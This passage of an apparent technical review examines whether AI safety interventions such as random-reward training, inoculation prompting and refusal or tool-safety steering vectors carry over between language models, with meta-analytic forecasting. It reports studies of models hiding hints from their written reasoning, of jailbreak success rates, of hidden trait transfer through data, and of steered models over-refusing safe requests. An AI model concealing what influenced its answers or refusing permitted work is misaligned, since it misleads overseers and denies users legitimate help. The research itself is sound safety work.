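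Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

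Contamination cannot be the whole story, though. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from the answers of a stronger reasoning model. They argue that capability is what matters, because a model that is mostly right loses less when rewards are handed out blindly. If n of G answers to a problem are right, the expected loss of credit to the right answers is

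n(G − n) / G.

With 16 answers per problem, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 are right, so it explains the smoother training of strong models better than the failure of weak models to improve. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, because the paper reports signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model's base model and its teacher.

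The best evidence against a pure contamination account comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It tested saved versions of one OLMo-2 model from different points in pretraining, all with the same architecture and size, on synthetic arithmetic problems. Random rewards added 4.3 points on average at the end of the main pretraining phase, and 26.8 shortly after the developer switched to a more selective mix of data. But four of eight runs produced most of the larger gain, and the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve versions from the later phase.

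Mao and colleagues also trained two of these versions on the same answers and random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points from one set of answers and 13.7 from another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. Because both versions learned from the same answers, the accuracy of those answers cannot explain the difference, although Chen, Li and colleagues' account would require it to.

Memorised answers probably explain much of the gain on MATH-500, but the OLMo-2 results show that pretraining can also prepare a model in ways unrelated to a leaked test. In both cases the intervention drew on something the model already had. A developer can check for memorisation by truncating test problems or writing new ones. A more general check is to try a sham version of the intervention, such as training with random rewards. If the sham works nearly as well as the real intervention on the source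 model, the developer should not expect the target model to respond in the same way. Inoculation prompting passed a check of this kind. Wichers and colleagues replaced the instruction with irrelevant ones, such as a request not to write C#, and these worked much less well.

### Settings tuned on the source model

Researchers usually choose a method's settings, such as the learning rate and prompt format, on the source model, and these settings may work poorly or even be harmful on another model. Chen, Li and colleagues switched off GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping. The Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its training broke down at around step 150.

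Test settings can also distort the baseline, and therefore the measured effect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how well the models performed before training. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the disputed baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 49.4% against 64.3%. Measured from the higher figure, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5, although the two baselines come from different test settings. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format alone considerably lowered the untreated model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training was adaptation to that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the original research group, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points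 without training.

When an intervention's effect disappears on the target model, a developer can check whether its settings are the cause by trying a few others. If the effect returns, the method still works and only the original settings failed to carry over. The developer should run the same search on the untreated target, because otherwise the comparison would be between a tuned model and an untuned one. The developer should also test the final choice on prompts not used in the search.

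### The language of use

An intervention's effect can depend on the user as well as the model. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten interacting copies of a language model, varied how many copies were instructed to behave in an aligned way, and scored each group on an index of harmful behaviour. Instructing more copies lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese.

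He then extended the test to 16 languages, in 1,174 simulations. The instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in eight languages, and had no effect or made it worse in the other eight. This differs from the better-known problem that safety training is weaker in languages with little training data, because here the intervention itself did harm. The reversal in Japanese also depended on the model, as described earlier.

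The evidence for the Japanese reversal is moderate at best, because the p-value is 0.038, Fukui devised the index himself, and groups of simulated agents differ greatly from ordinary use. He also found a correlation of 0.47 between the direction of the effect and a measure of how far a culture accepts hierarchy, but with only 16 languages this could be chance (p = 0.064), and it is too weak to forecast the effect in an untested language. The only dependable check is to test the target model with and without the intervention in each language its users will speak, and to report each language's results separately, since an average could hide a reversal.

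### Calculating the effect on the target from a known moderator

Once a developer has identified a moderator and measured it on both models, simple arithmetic can turn the source's results into a forecast. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, two researchers on causal inference, worked out the conditions under which a causal effect found in one population can be carried over to another. They call this transportability. In the simplest case,

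effect on target = Σ_z effect(z) × P_target(z).

Here z is a value of the moderator, effect(z) is the effect on the source in cases with that value, and P_target(z) is the share of such cases in the target. In the invented example below, the moderator is whether the model follows the instruction the intervention relies on.

| | Effect, in points | Share of cases, source | Share of cases, target |
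|---|---|---|---|
| Model follows the instruction | −20 | 80% | 10% |
| Model does not follow it | +5 | 20% | 90% |

For the source model, the overall effect is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 5 = −15, a large improvement. For the target, it is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 5 = +2.5, so the intervention makes the model slightly worse. The sign reverses even though the intervention is the same. The overall effect is zero when a model follows the instruction in 20% of cases, so the developer mainly needs to know whether the target follows it more or less often than that.

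The developer has to sort the cases by something the intervention does not change. Sorting them by behaviour under the intervention would mix the moderator (the factor that changes the effect's size or sign) with the effect itself. One way to avoid this is to attach a harmless test instruction to every prompt before applying the intervention and record where the model obeys it.

The formula also assumes that effect(z) is the same in both models and that only the shares differ. If the target gained 5 points instead of 20 where it followed the instruction, the overall effect would be +4. The assumption fails when a second moderator differs between the models, or when the categories are too coarse. For example, "writes Python" is too coarse a category for Shao and colleagues' data, because accuracy depends on whether the code is good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 33 points more accurate in answers with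 Python than in those without, while Qwen2.5-7B was 22 points less accurate. Applying the first model's figure to the second would have predicted the wrong sign.

Even measurements taken on the target model can lead to wrong predictions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6% overall and 39.9% on the answers where it chose to use Python. Forcing it to use Python every time lowered its score by 19.4 points, although those figures suggested a drop of about 2. This may be because a model performs differently when forced into a method than when it picks the method itself. An intervention can also have different effects on models that currently perform equally well. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo versions that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%.

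A less obvious weakness is that the target may consist mostly of cases that were rare in the source. In the invented example, the +5 effect is estimated from only a fifth of the source's cases but gets 90% of the weight in the target. If the true effect in those cases is anywhere between 0 and +10, the source's overall effect stays between −16 and −14, while the target's could range from −2 to +7. If the source always follows the instruction, it provides no estimate for the cases where the target does not.

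### The extrapolator's circle

To confirm that effect(z) is equal in both models, the developer would have to measure it on the target, which is the test the formula was meant to replace. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. To show that two systems are similar enough for a result to carry over, a researcher may already need to know what the extrapolation was supposed to reveal about the second system.

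Steel replies that after working out the mechanism in the source step by step, researchers need to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ. If any difference at an earlier stage must show up at a later one, they can check just the later stage. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. To judge which animal is the better guide to humans, toxicologists could compare how each species processes the toxin, without first finding out how often it gives people cancer.

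Researchers can test this reply on language models with inoculation prompting. Its inventors propose that the instruction first draws out the bad behaviour, which then makes the harmful examples less surprising. Models are most likely to differ in the first step, which a developer can check with just a set of prompts. Wichers and colleagues found correlations that support this check, but they compared different instructions on one model, and a developer who wants to transfer the method needs to compare different models.

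The check was wrong in both directions. Three instructions drew out a lot of sycophancy from Gemma 2B but did not work very well as inoculation. No instruction drew out any cheating from the base version of Qwen2-7B, yet inoculation worked there. In Riché and colleagues' experiment with another base model, the instructions also failed to draw out the behaviour, but inoculation did poorly.

Steel's advice to look at a later stage suggests a better check: a developer could measure how much the instruction lowers the untreated target's training loss on the harmful examples, that is, how much more probable it makes them under the model. This requires running the model over the data once, without training it. It might also detect an instruction that works without producing any visible bad behaviour, as may have happened on Qwen2. Riché and colleagues report that their adapters lower the initial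 loss, which fits the proposed mechanism, but researchers still need to test whether the size of the drop predicts success on a new model.

The approach works less well when researchers disagree about the mechanism, as they do about random rewards. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping, which they say favours behaviour that is already likely. Chen, Li and colleagues object that clipping affected at most 0.2% of the training signal on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A developer who believes the first account would check the target model for likely and useful habits. One who believes Wu and colleagues would check for memorised answers, and the same model could pass one check and fail the other. The reversal on OLMo raises a similar problem, because a developer would have had to suspect the right stage before seeing the result.

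The circle matters more when the target is hard to test, so it matters little for a system prompt, which is easy to test directly. For a training method on a large model, comparing stages can save an expensive run, though it gives better reason to reject a method when a stage fails than to trust it when a stage passes. With steering vectors, the stage most likely to differ is how the model's activations represent the behaviour, so comparing only the answers could miss the difference.

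## Checking whether the models share the representation the intervention uses

A steering vector can carry over from one model to another only if it represents the same thing in both. Researchers check this by comparing the two models' activations and by moving vectors from one model to the other. When they report that a vector transfers, they may mean that they found a way to convert it, that the converted vector changed the target model's behaviour, that the change was in the intended direction, or that the intended change came without new side effects. A release decision depends mostly on the direction of the change and the side effects, which are harder to establish.

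### How a steering vector works

A model's activations are a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer adds its output to this list, and the running total, called the residual stream, is the next layer's input. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers treat these numbers as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where some directions correspond to concepts, such as whether a request is harmful.

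To find such a direction, they run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract:

v = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used 100 prompts of each kind, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and scaled the result to length 1. To steer the model, they then added the vector to the activations h at one layer while the model wrote its answer:

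h ← h + αv.

The strength α needs care, because a weak push may do nothing and a strong one can make the text incoherent.

Researchers can also build the vector from the model's behavior. Bonás and colleagues studied tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for instance to filter a list of job applicants. They sampled four responses to each prompt and weighted the prompt's activation by its share of unsafe calls minus the average share. If the average was 25%, a prompt with two unsafe responses out of four got a weight of +0.25, and a prompt with none got −0.25. Subtracting the resulting vector should make unsafe calls rarer. This method needs a model that makes unsafe calls fairly often, so a developer whose target model rarely makes them may have to build the vector on a source model that makes more.

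### The claim that models come to represent concepts similarly

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models converge on similar representations because they learn from so much data. If this is right, harmful requests should have the same position relative to other concepts in every large model, and only the coordinates should differ.

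Some evidence that models share representations comes from the vectors they assign to tokens. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) took the same 20,000 tokens from each model in a family and measured how similar the model's vectors were for each pair of tokens. These similarities were strongly correlated between most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, even though the models had different numbers of dimensions. The correlations were low in the Gemma 2 family. Models in one family share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, so even the high correlations are weak evidence that models from different developers share representations.

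Kim and Han compared the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. They ran one model from each on the same 300 prompts and described every steering vector by its similarity to the model's activation on each prompt. This gave each vector a list of 300 numbers that they could compare across models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For refusal, the similarity between the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi vectors averaged 0.91, which is good evidence that these four models represent harmful requests in a similar way. Their similarity to Gemma's refusal vector averaged only 0.27, and for factual questions the similarities to Gemma were slightly negative.

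The figures for the four similar models are probably somewhat too high, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model where the families agreed best. Gemma's figures may understate what it has in common with the others, because comparing anchors involves no fitting. Gemma could represent the same concepts in a different arrangement that a fitted map would still match.

Models can also process the same sentence differently. *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) measured how strongly the words of a sentence are connected through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens in most language models. When an English sentence changed from active to passive voice, connectivity in the early layers of Phi-3-mini fell from about 0.90 to as low as 0.08. It hardly changed in the Llama and Mistral models, or in Phi-4, a later model in the same family as Phi-3-mini. Kim and Han found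 that Phi-4 was well aligned with Llama, Qwen and Mistral, but because versions can differ this much, an alignment measured on one version of a model may not hold for earlier or later versions.

Some of what models share seems to depend on their starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Other models they fine-tuned on these numbers picked up the trait, although the numbers had no visible connection to it. This happened mainly when both models had the same starting weights, and it usually failed between different base models. Training the target on text written by a source model may therefore pass on traits, wanted or unwanted, that the same text would not pass to a model from another family. Filtering the text by meaning would not reliably prevent this.

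### How researchers move a vector to another model

Even when two models represent a concept similarly, the developer usually has to convert the vector. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, cite earlier work in which a vector copied without conversion did not transfer, although *Turning the Spell Around* reported a successful direct swap between two Qwen2.5 models. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to carry safety interventions from smaller to larger models. Bonás and colleagues did the same for tool calls, in these steps:

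1. They ran both models on the same harmless prompts and recorded the activations at one layer of each. They used 1,024 prompts to fit the map, 512 to choose its settings and 512 to measure its error.
2. They fitted a matrix W and an offset b so that h_target ≈ W h_source + b. To avoid fitting noise, they first reduced each model's activations to their 256 main components and penalised large coefficients.
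3. They multiplied the source's vector by W and scaled the result to length 1. The offset drops out, because a steering vector is a difference between activations: (W h₁ + b) − (W h₂ + b) = W(h₁ − h₂).
4. They chose a strength by trying several on the target.
5. They compared the target's behaviour with the converted vector to its behaviour without any vector, with random vectors and with a vector built on the target itself.

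The layers can be at different relative depths in the two models. For the Ministral models, Bonás and colleagues went from layer 21 of 34 to layer 20 of 40, and for the Llama models from layer 26 of 32 to layer 78 of 80. They picked the layer at which a simple classifier could best predict unsafe calls from the activations. They tried six strengths for the vector on 17 scenarios and ruled out any that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by more than five points. If none of the rest helped, they used no vector.

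This selection makes a transfer look more reliable than it would be if the developer copied the source's settings. Before the researchers measure the final effect, they test the vector on the target and drop the strengths that don't help. Bosco and Srinivasan also report that reusing one model's layers and strengths on another fails.

Researchers have found two ways to get a map without fitting it to paired activations. Lee, Weber and colleagues fitted theirs to the vectors that two models use to turn their final activations into tokens. They matched 100,000 tokens, so they needed no prompts, but the models had to share a vocabulary. Kim and Han's anchors also define a map. With one source model it amounts, apart from scale, to

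W = A_targetᵀ A_source,

where each row of A is one model's activation on one anchor, after centring and scaling to length 1. The converted vector is a weighted sum of the target's anchor activations, and the anchors most similar to the source's vector get the most weight. With several source models, Kim and Han averaged the 300-number descriptions before converting them.

### Why a working map does not prove a shared representation

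A flexible map can succeed even if the two models have little in common. Suppose researchers fit W on the same harmful and harmless requests that they used to build the vector. If they have fewer prompts than dimensions, W can usually reproduce the target's activations exactly. Then

W v_source = (average target activation on harmful requests) − (average target activation on harmless requests) = v_target.

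A map fitted on harmful requests returns the target's own vector almost regardless of how the source represents harm. Bonás and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the map on harmless text, which doesn't include the target's responses to harmful requests. Kim and Han avoided it only in part, because they took 80 of their 300 anchors from safety benchmarks, including one on which they later tested refusals. They did check that no prompt was used both as an anchor and in the tests.

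Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether a representation of harm carries over from Llama and Mistral, which use attention, to Falcon-Mamba, which passes information along through a state that it updates at every token. They fitted a map between the models' activations on both harmful and harmless prompts, but allowed it only to rotate the activations. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so the map can fit well only if the prompts are arranged in much the same way in both models.

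They then used the rotation to transfer a detector for harmful prompts to the target, and scored it by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). When they left the hardest category of prompts out of the fitting, the transferred detector scored 0.75 on it, almost as high as the target's own detector at 0.78. As a control, they fitted the rotation on pairs in which the two models had read different prompts, and the score fell to 0.33. The result covers only one concept, but it is the best evidence here that separately trained models can share a representation of harm, because the architectures differ so much and the rotation had so little freedom.

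The transferred detector also helped when the researchers had only a few labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on harmless prompts, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts from a category it had not seen, while a detector built from the same few labels caught 62.8%. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts resembled the labelled ones.

Detecting a concept is easier than controlling behaviour with it. Bosco and Srinivasan could read harmfulness almost perfectly from one component of Falcon-Mamba, but holding that component constant did not change the model's refusals. A map's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much the vector will affect behaviour. Bonás and colleagues' map for the Llama models had more than twice the prediction error of their Ministral map (0.60 against 0.25, where 0 is perfect), yet the Llama vector had the larger effect.

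### Whether the converted vector makes the target safer

Kim and Han built a refusal vector from Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models and converted it for Mistral-7B. The table shows how often Mistral responded safely to harmful requests from three benchmarks, with every vector at the same strength (α = 5).

| Benchmark | No vector | Converted vector | Mistral's own vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
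| JailbreakBench | 33% | 65% | 54% | 47% |
| XSTest | 86% | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| WildJailbreak | 81% | 86% | 89% | 82% |

The converted vector helped on all three benchmarks and did better than Mistral's own vector on two. Kim and Han's headline gains of 43 points on JailbreakBench and 46 on XSTest are larger than those in the table because they compare a push towards refusal with an equally strong push away from it. A developer would compare the steered model with the unsteered one, and those gains are 32 and 14 points. The 32-point gain on JailbreakBench still overstates what the concept of refusal contributes, because a random vector raised the rate by 14 points. Only one random vector was tested, and another might have raised the rate more or less.

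Bonás and colleagues moved vectors from smaller to larger models in three families. They measured unsafe tool calls when the system prompt did not tell the model to refuse harmful requests.

| Family | Smaller model, without and with vector | Effect, in points | Larger model, without and with vector | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3, 8B to 14B | 20.6%, 14.6% | −6.0 | 18.6%, 10.9% | −7.7 |
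| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | 69.5%, 42.8% | −26.5 | 48.4%, 13.0% | −35.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 2.4%, no vector chosen | – | 1.0%, no vector chosen | – |

(Some effects differ slightly from the difference between the rates because the researchers left out pairs of responses with a missing label.)

In both families that allowed a test, the effect kept its direction and was at least as large on the bigger model. The Qwen models made no calls on the selection scenarios that a vector could have prevented, so there was no basis for choosing a vector strength, and their result is not evidence for or against transfer. The remaining evidence comes from two pairs of models, each within one family, and from 40 test scenarios that fall into 19 groups of related requests. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −12.6 to −1.9 points on the larger Ministral model and from −46.5 to −23.2 on the larger Llama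 model. The Llama effect is a reduction of 12 to 39 points, depending on which AI judge scored the calls.

The controls gave mixed results. Random vectors changed the larger models' rates by at most 1.6 points, so the effects do not come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. But when Bonás and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-70B towards unsafe calls, a vector built from shuffled labels had an effect of 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the converted vector. This suggests that a vector can strongly change behaviour without capturing the concept it is labelled with.

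Similar vectors do not guarantee similar effects. Bonás and colleagues built separate vectors from prompts in five languages and tested each one in the other four. The five vectors were most alike in Ministral-3-8B, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but that model showed the smallest effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors lowered unsafe calls by an average of 44 points in their own language but only 20 in another. Vectors from other languages lowered unsafe calls in Hindi by only 5 points, while the Hindi vector lowered them by 40. A converted vector could therefore work on the target model in English but have little effect in Hindi.

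Lee, Weber and colleagues also report that their token-based map works for steering. They steered Llama3-8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, for behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. They had the model choose between two given answers and measured how the probabilities changed. This is weaker evidence about safety than what a model writes when it answers freely.

A developer who can run all these tests on the target could often build a vector directly on that model. Bonás and colleagues found that converted vectors had no consistent advantage over those built on the larger model. Conversion is most useful when there are too few examples from the target, because it rarely misbehaves or labels are scarce. Conversion, like steering, requires access to the target's activations.

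### Steering methods that fail on other models

A developer can also carry over the method and build a new vector on each model. This removes any conversion error, but the results still vary a lot between models. Earlier studies had tried each steering method on only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of these models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

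Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, condense worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector that should make the model do the task without examples. The third, DoLa, uses no vector and is meant to make models more truthful. It compares the next-token probabilities computed from an earlier layer and the final layer, and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models and tuned its settings for each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the first Llama 7B model's accuracy at picking the true answer from 26% to 32%. Qwen 2 72B's accuracy fell from 44% to 39% even with the best settings, and most of the other models' accuracy hardly changed.

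DoLa compares a late layer with an early one to favor true answers, which assumes that facts emerge gradually over the layers. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that this assumption is false. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so the early layers provided little useful contrast. A developer could check where these probabilities begin to rise in a target model before trying DoLa.

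These tests covered factual and language tasks, but steering for safety has been just as uneven. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more open about what influences their answers in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. They steered each model with vectors built from its own activations.

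On Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and by 10 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. On MMLU, it also cut the share of hint-following answers that hid the hint from 31% to 5%. The same method had almost no effect on either set for Qwen-3.5 9B and the smaller Gemma-3 4B. Qwen's vectors from different datasets were moderately similar, so the method had found a fairly consistent direction, but steering along it barely changed what the model wrote.

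Nguyen and colleagues also found that a vector's effect depended much more on the questions it was used on than on the questions it was built from. Some vectors had no effect on the dataset they were built from but worked on another. Before converting a vector, a developer with enough examples could therefore build one on the target model and test it on the planned use. If the target's own vector has no effect on that use, a converted one is unlikely to help, although Kim and Han's results show that a converted vector can sometimes do better than the target's own. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison between the models is imperfect because they chose the steering layer separately for each combination of model, dataset and hint, using classifiers that had overfitted their training data. Some of the failures may therefore come from a badly chosen layer.

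The point in a layer where researchers take the activations may also matter. Bosco and Srinivasan built refusal vectors from a layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. On Falcon-Mamba, such a vector lowered the success rate of one type of attack from 98% to about 5%. A vector built from the residual stream made the model produce repetitive text at the strengths they used, although they also found a narrow range of lower strengths at which it worked. Kim and Han, and Bonás and colleagues, built their vectors from the residual stream and saw safer behaviour, so residual-stream vectors do not always cause this problem.

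An intervention may have an effect in the same direction on several models but work differently in each. Noël built a vector on each of three models to help with passive sentences and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity fell by 9.5% on Phi-3-mini, 19.6% on Mistral-7B and 26.8% on Llama-3B. The vector also restored 36% of the lost connectivity between words on Phi-3-mini, but 1% on Llama-3B, which had no such fault. The perplexity scores alone might have suggested that the vectors repaired the same fault in all three models.

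### Whether the side effects are the same

Steering affects everything a model writes while the vector is active, so a developer has to measure more than the behaviour the vector is meant to change. In Bonás and colleagues' study, the side effects were small but differed between models. On 914 ordinary tool tasks, the safety vector lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B but did not lower it on Llama-3.1-70B. The loss was 0.4 points on the smaller Ministral model and 0.8 on the larger. All these tasks were in English, so a loss of ability in other languages would not have shown up.

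Kim and Han's results suggest that steering can do more serious damage. They tested each vector only on the behaviour it was built for, so they do not report the refusal vector's effect on maths. But in their separate maths test, a random vector at the same strength lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 64% to 14%. The refusal vector may well have done similar damage at the strength that gave the best refusal rates. Nguyen and colleagues found milder side effects. Steering made 2 to 3% more of the answers on their hardest question set incoherent or repetitive, and lowered accuracy by up to 7 points on MMLU with Gemma-3 12B, the combination in which steering had worked best.

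A refusal vector can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Bosco and Srinivasan steered Falcon-Mamba on every prompt, it refused 86% of safe requests that sounded harmful, compared with 12% without steering. Steering only when a detector flagged the prompt as harmful brought the figure back to 12%, but they had trained the detector on requests of this kind. On a harder set of harmless requests, the model refused 46% even with the detector. Sending a fixed refusal whenever the detector flagged a prompt worked as well as steering, so a developer who has such a detector for the target model may not need the vector.

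## Estimating the effect on an untested model from several tested ones

When a developer can't compare two models' internals, or the comparison is inconclusive, they can still use results from the tested models to make a statistical forecast of the intervention's effect on an untested one. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they predict a treatment's effect at one hospital from its results at several others. Their methods give a range for the effect on the new model and a rough probability that the intervention will make it worse. Both estimates assume that the new model is the same kind of model as the tested ones.

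### Why the average does not describe a new model

Researchers who test an intervention on several models often report the average effect with a 95% confidence interval. This interval shows how precisely they know the average, but gives little information about how far the effect on a single model may be from it. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares two sets of results. The first contains eight real trials of albumin treatment for critically ill patients, whose results vary no more than chance would explain. The second contains 80 invented trials with very different results, some in opposite directions. The two sets have the same average and confidence interval, but a doctor could expect roughly the average effect at the next hospital only in the first case.

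Testing more models narrows the confidence interval for the average effect but does not reduce how much the effect really varies between models. A developer with one target model therefore needs an estimate of that variation as well as the average.

### The random-effects model

The usual method divides each measured effect into three parts:

measured effect = average effect + this model's deviation + sampling error.

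The deviations are real differences between models, and their variance is called τ² (tau squared). Its square root, τ, measures heterogeneity as the typical distance, in percentage points, between one model's true effect and the average. Sampling error comes from testing each model on a limited number of prompts.

Suppose a developer has tested an intervention on eight models and measured effects of −12, −10, −9, −8, −7, −6, −1 and +3 points, where negative values are improvements. Each effect has a standard error of 2 points. About 700 prompts per condition would give that precision if the rate of bad behaviour fell from 20% to 12%. For a training method, the standard error should also include the variation between training runs.

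| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | −50 / 8 | −6.25 |
| Variance of the measured effects | 171.5 / 7 | 24.5 |
| Real variance between models, τ² | 24.5 − 2² | 20.5 (τ ≈ 4.5) |
| Standard error of the average | √(24.5 / 8) | 1.75 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | −6.25 ± 2.365 × 1.75 | −10.4 to −2.1 |
| Standard deviation for one new model | √(20.5 + 1.75²) | 4.85 |
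| 95% prediction interval for one new model | −6.25 ± 2.447 × 4.85 | −18.1 to +5.6 |

(171.5 is the sum of the squared distances from the average.)

The confidence interval lies entirely below zero, so the intervention clearly helps on average. The prediction interval, the range in which the developer should expect the effect on one new model to fall, extends well above zero. The chance of harm is about 12%, which is the probability that a t-distributed variable with 6 degrees of freedom exceeds 6.25 / 4.85 = 1.29.

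The multiplier 2.447 is larger than the usual 1.96 because eight models give only a rough estimate of τ. Higgins and colleagues take it from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of studies minus two, so their formula needs at least three studies. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this choice ad hoc. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, subtract only one, in line with Cochrane's newer recommendation. Subtracting one would change the interval to −17.7 to +5.2 and leave the chance of harm at 12%.

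Siemens and colleagues also recommend reporting the expected share of cases in which the effect is large enough to matter. In the example, about 60% of comparable models would improve by at least 5 points, and about 7% would get worse by at least 2 points. A developer can choose these thresholds for the planned use.

If the target already misbehaves rarely, part of the interval may be impossible. When the tested models have very different starting rates, it is better to do the same calculation on the logarithms of the proportional effects and then apply the result to the target's starting rate.

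### How far to trust the 12%

The chance of harm depends heavily on τ, and eight backbones give only an imprecise estimate of it. A standard 95% interval for τ runs from 2.6 to 9.9 points. If the average is exactly −6.25, the chance of harm is about 1% when τ is 2.6 and about 26% when τ is 9.9.

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of sets of studies in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* to see how well prediction intervals work. With seven studies and a lot of real variation between them, most methods, including the one used here, captured 80 to 90% of new effects on average, short of the intended 95%. Individual intervals could capture far more or far less than that average. With five studies, 60% of the best method's intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, but a few covered only 20 to 60%. A developer has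 only one interval and cannot tell whether its coverage is high or low.

Testing more backbones would not remove the risk either. Even if tests on thousands of backbones gave the same average and the same τ, the intervention's effect would still be between −15.1 and +2.6 for 95% of models, and it would harm about 8% of all models.

The calculation also assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve around the average. This may not hold, because a moderator can split the effects into two separate groups, and a single average and τ would describe neither group. A developer who knows the moderator should use the transportability formula instead. If different teams tested the backbones with different prompts or scoring methods, τ will also include the differences between their tests.

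### Testing for effects of opposite sign

In the example, one backbone got worse by 3 points, which could easily be chance given a standard error of 2. In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test for whether a treatment really has opposite effects in different groups. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, gives the formulas. The developer divides each effect by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares separately for the models that improved and the models that got worse. The smaller of the two sums is the test statistic.

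Here the seven backbones that improved give 118.75, and the one that got worse gives (3/2)² = 2.25. The p-value for 2.25 is about 0.58, so the test gives no evidence of a sign reversal.

That is weak reassurance, because the test rarely detects reversals. With eight backbones, the smaller sum must exceed about 9.3 to be significant at the 5% level. If only one backbone were harmed, its measured effect would have to be at least +6.1 points to reach that threshold. If its true effect were +3 points, the test would detect the reversal less than 10% of the time, and the developer would need roughly seven times as many prompts per model to raise this to 80%.

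In *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996) calculated how the test performs in ordinary medical trials. One example is a trial with ten groups of patients, large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit. If the treatment harms two groups by as much as it helps on average, the test has at most a 35% chance of detecting that the effects have opposite signs. If it harms only one group, the chance is at most 22%. In one of their simulations with five groups, researchers would have detected the average benefit 94% of the time and some variation between groups 77% of the time, but the opposite signs only 4% of the time. Boos and colleagues warn that researchers who miss the opposite signs may wrongly dismiss the variation as unimportant.

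They suggest measuring the variation instead by dividing the standard deviation of the true effects by the average effect. If this ratio is 0.5, about 2% of groups would be harmed, and if it is 1, about 16% would be. The ratio in the example is 0.72. If one backbone looks suspicious, a developer can also test it again with more prompts, which takes less work than retesting all eight.

### Models from one family count for less than their number

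Because models in one family have so much in common, the second one tested adds less information than the first. If each family contributes m models, and the effects on two models from one family have a correlation of ρ, then n models are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating the average. Eight models from two families, with a correlation of 0.7, are worth about 2.6.

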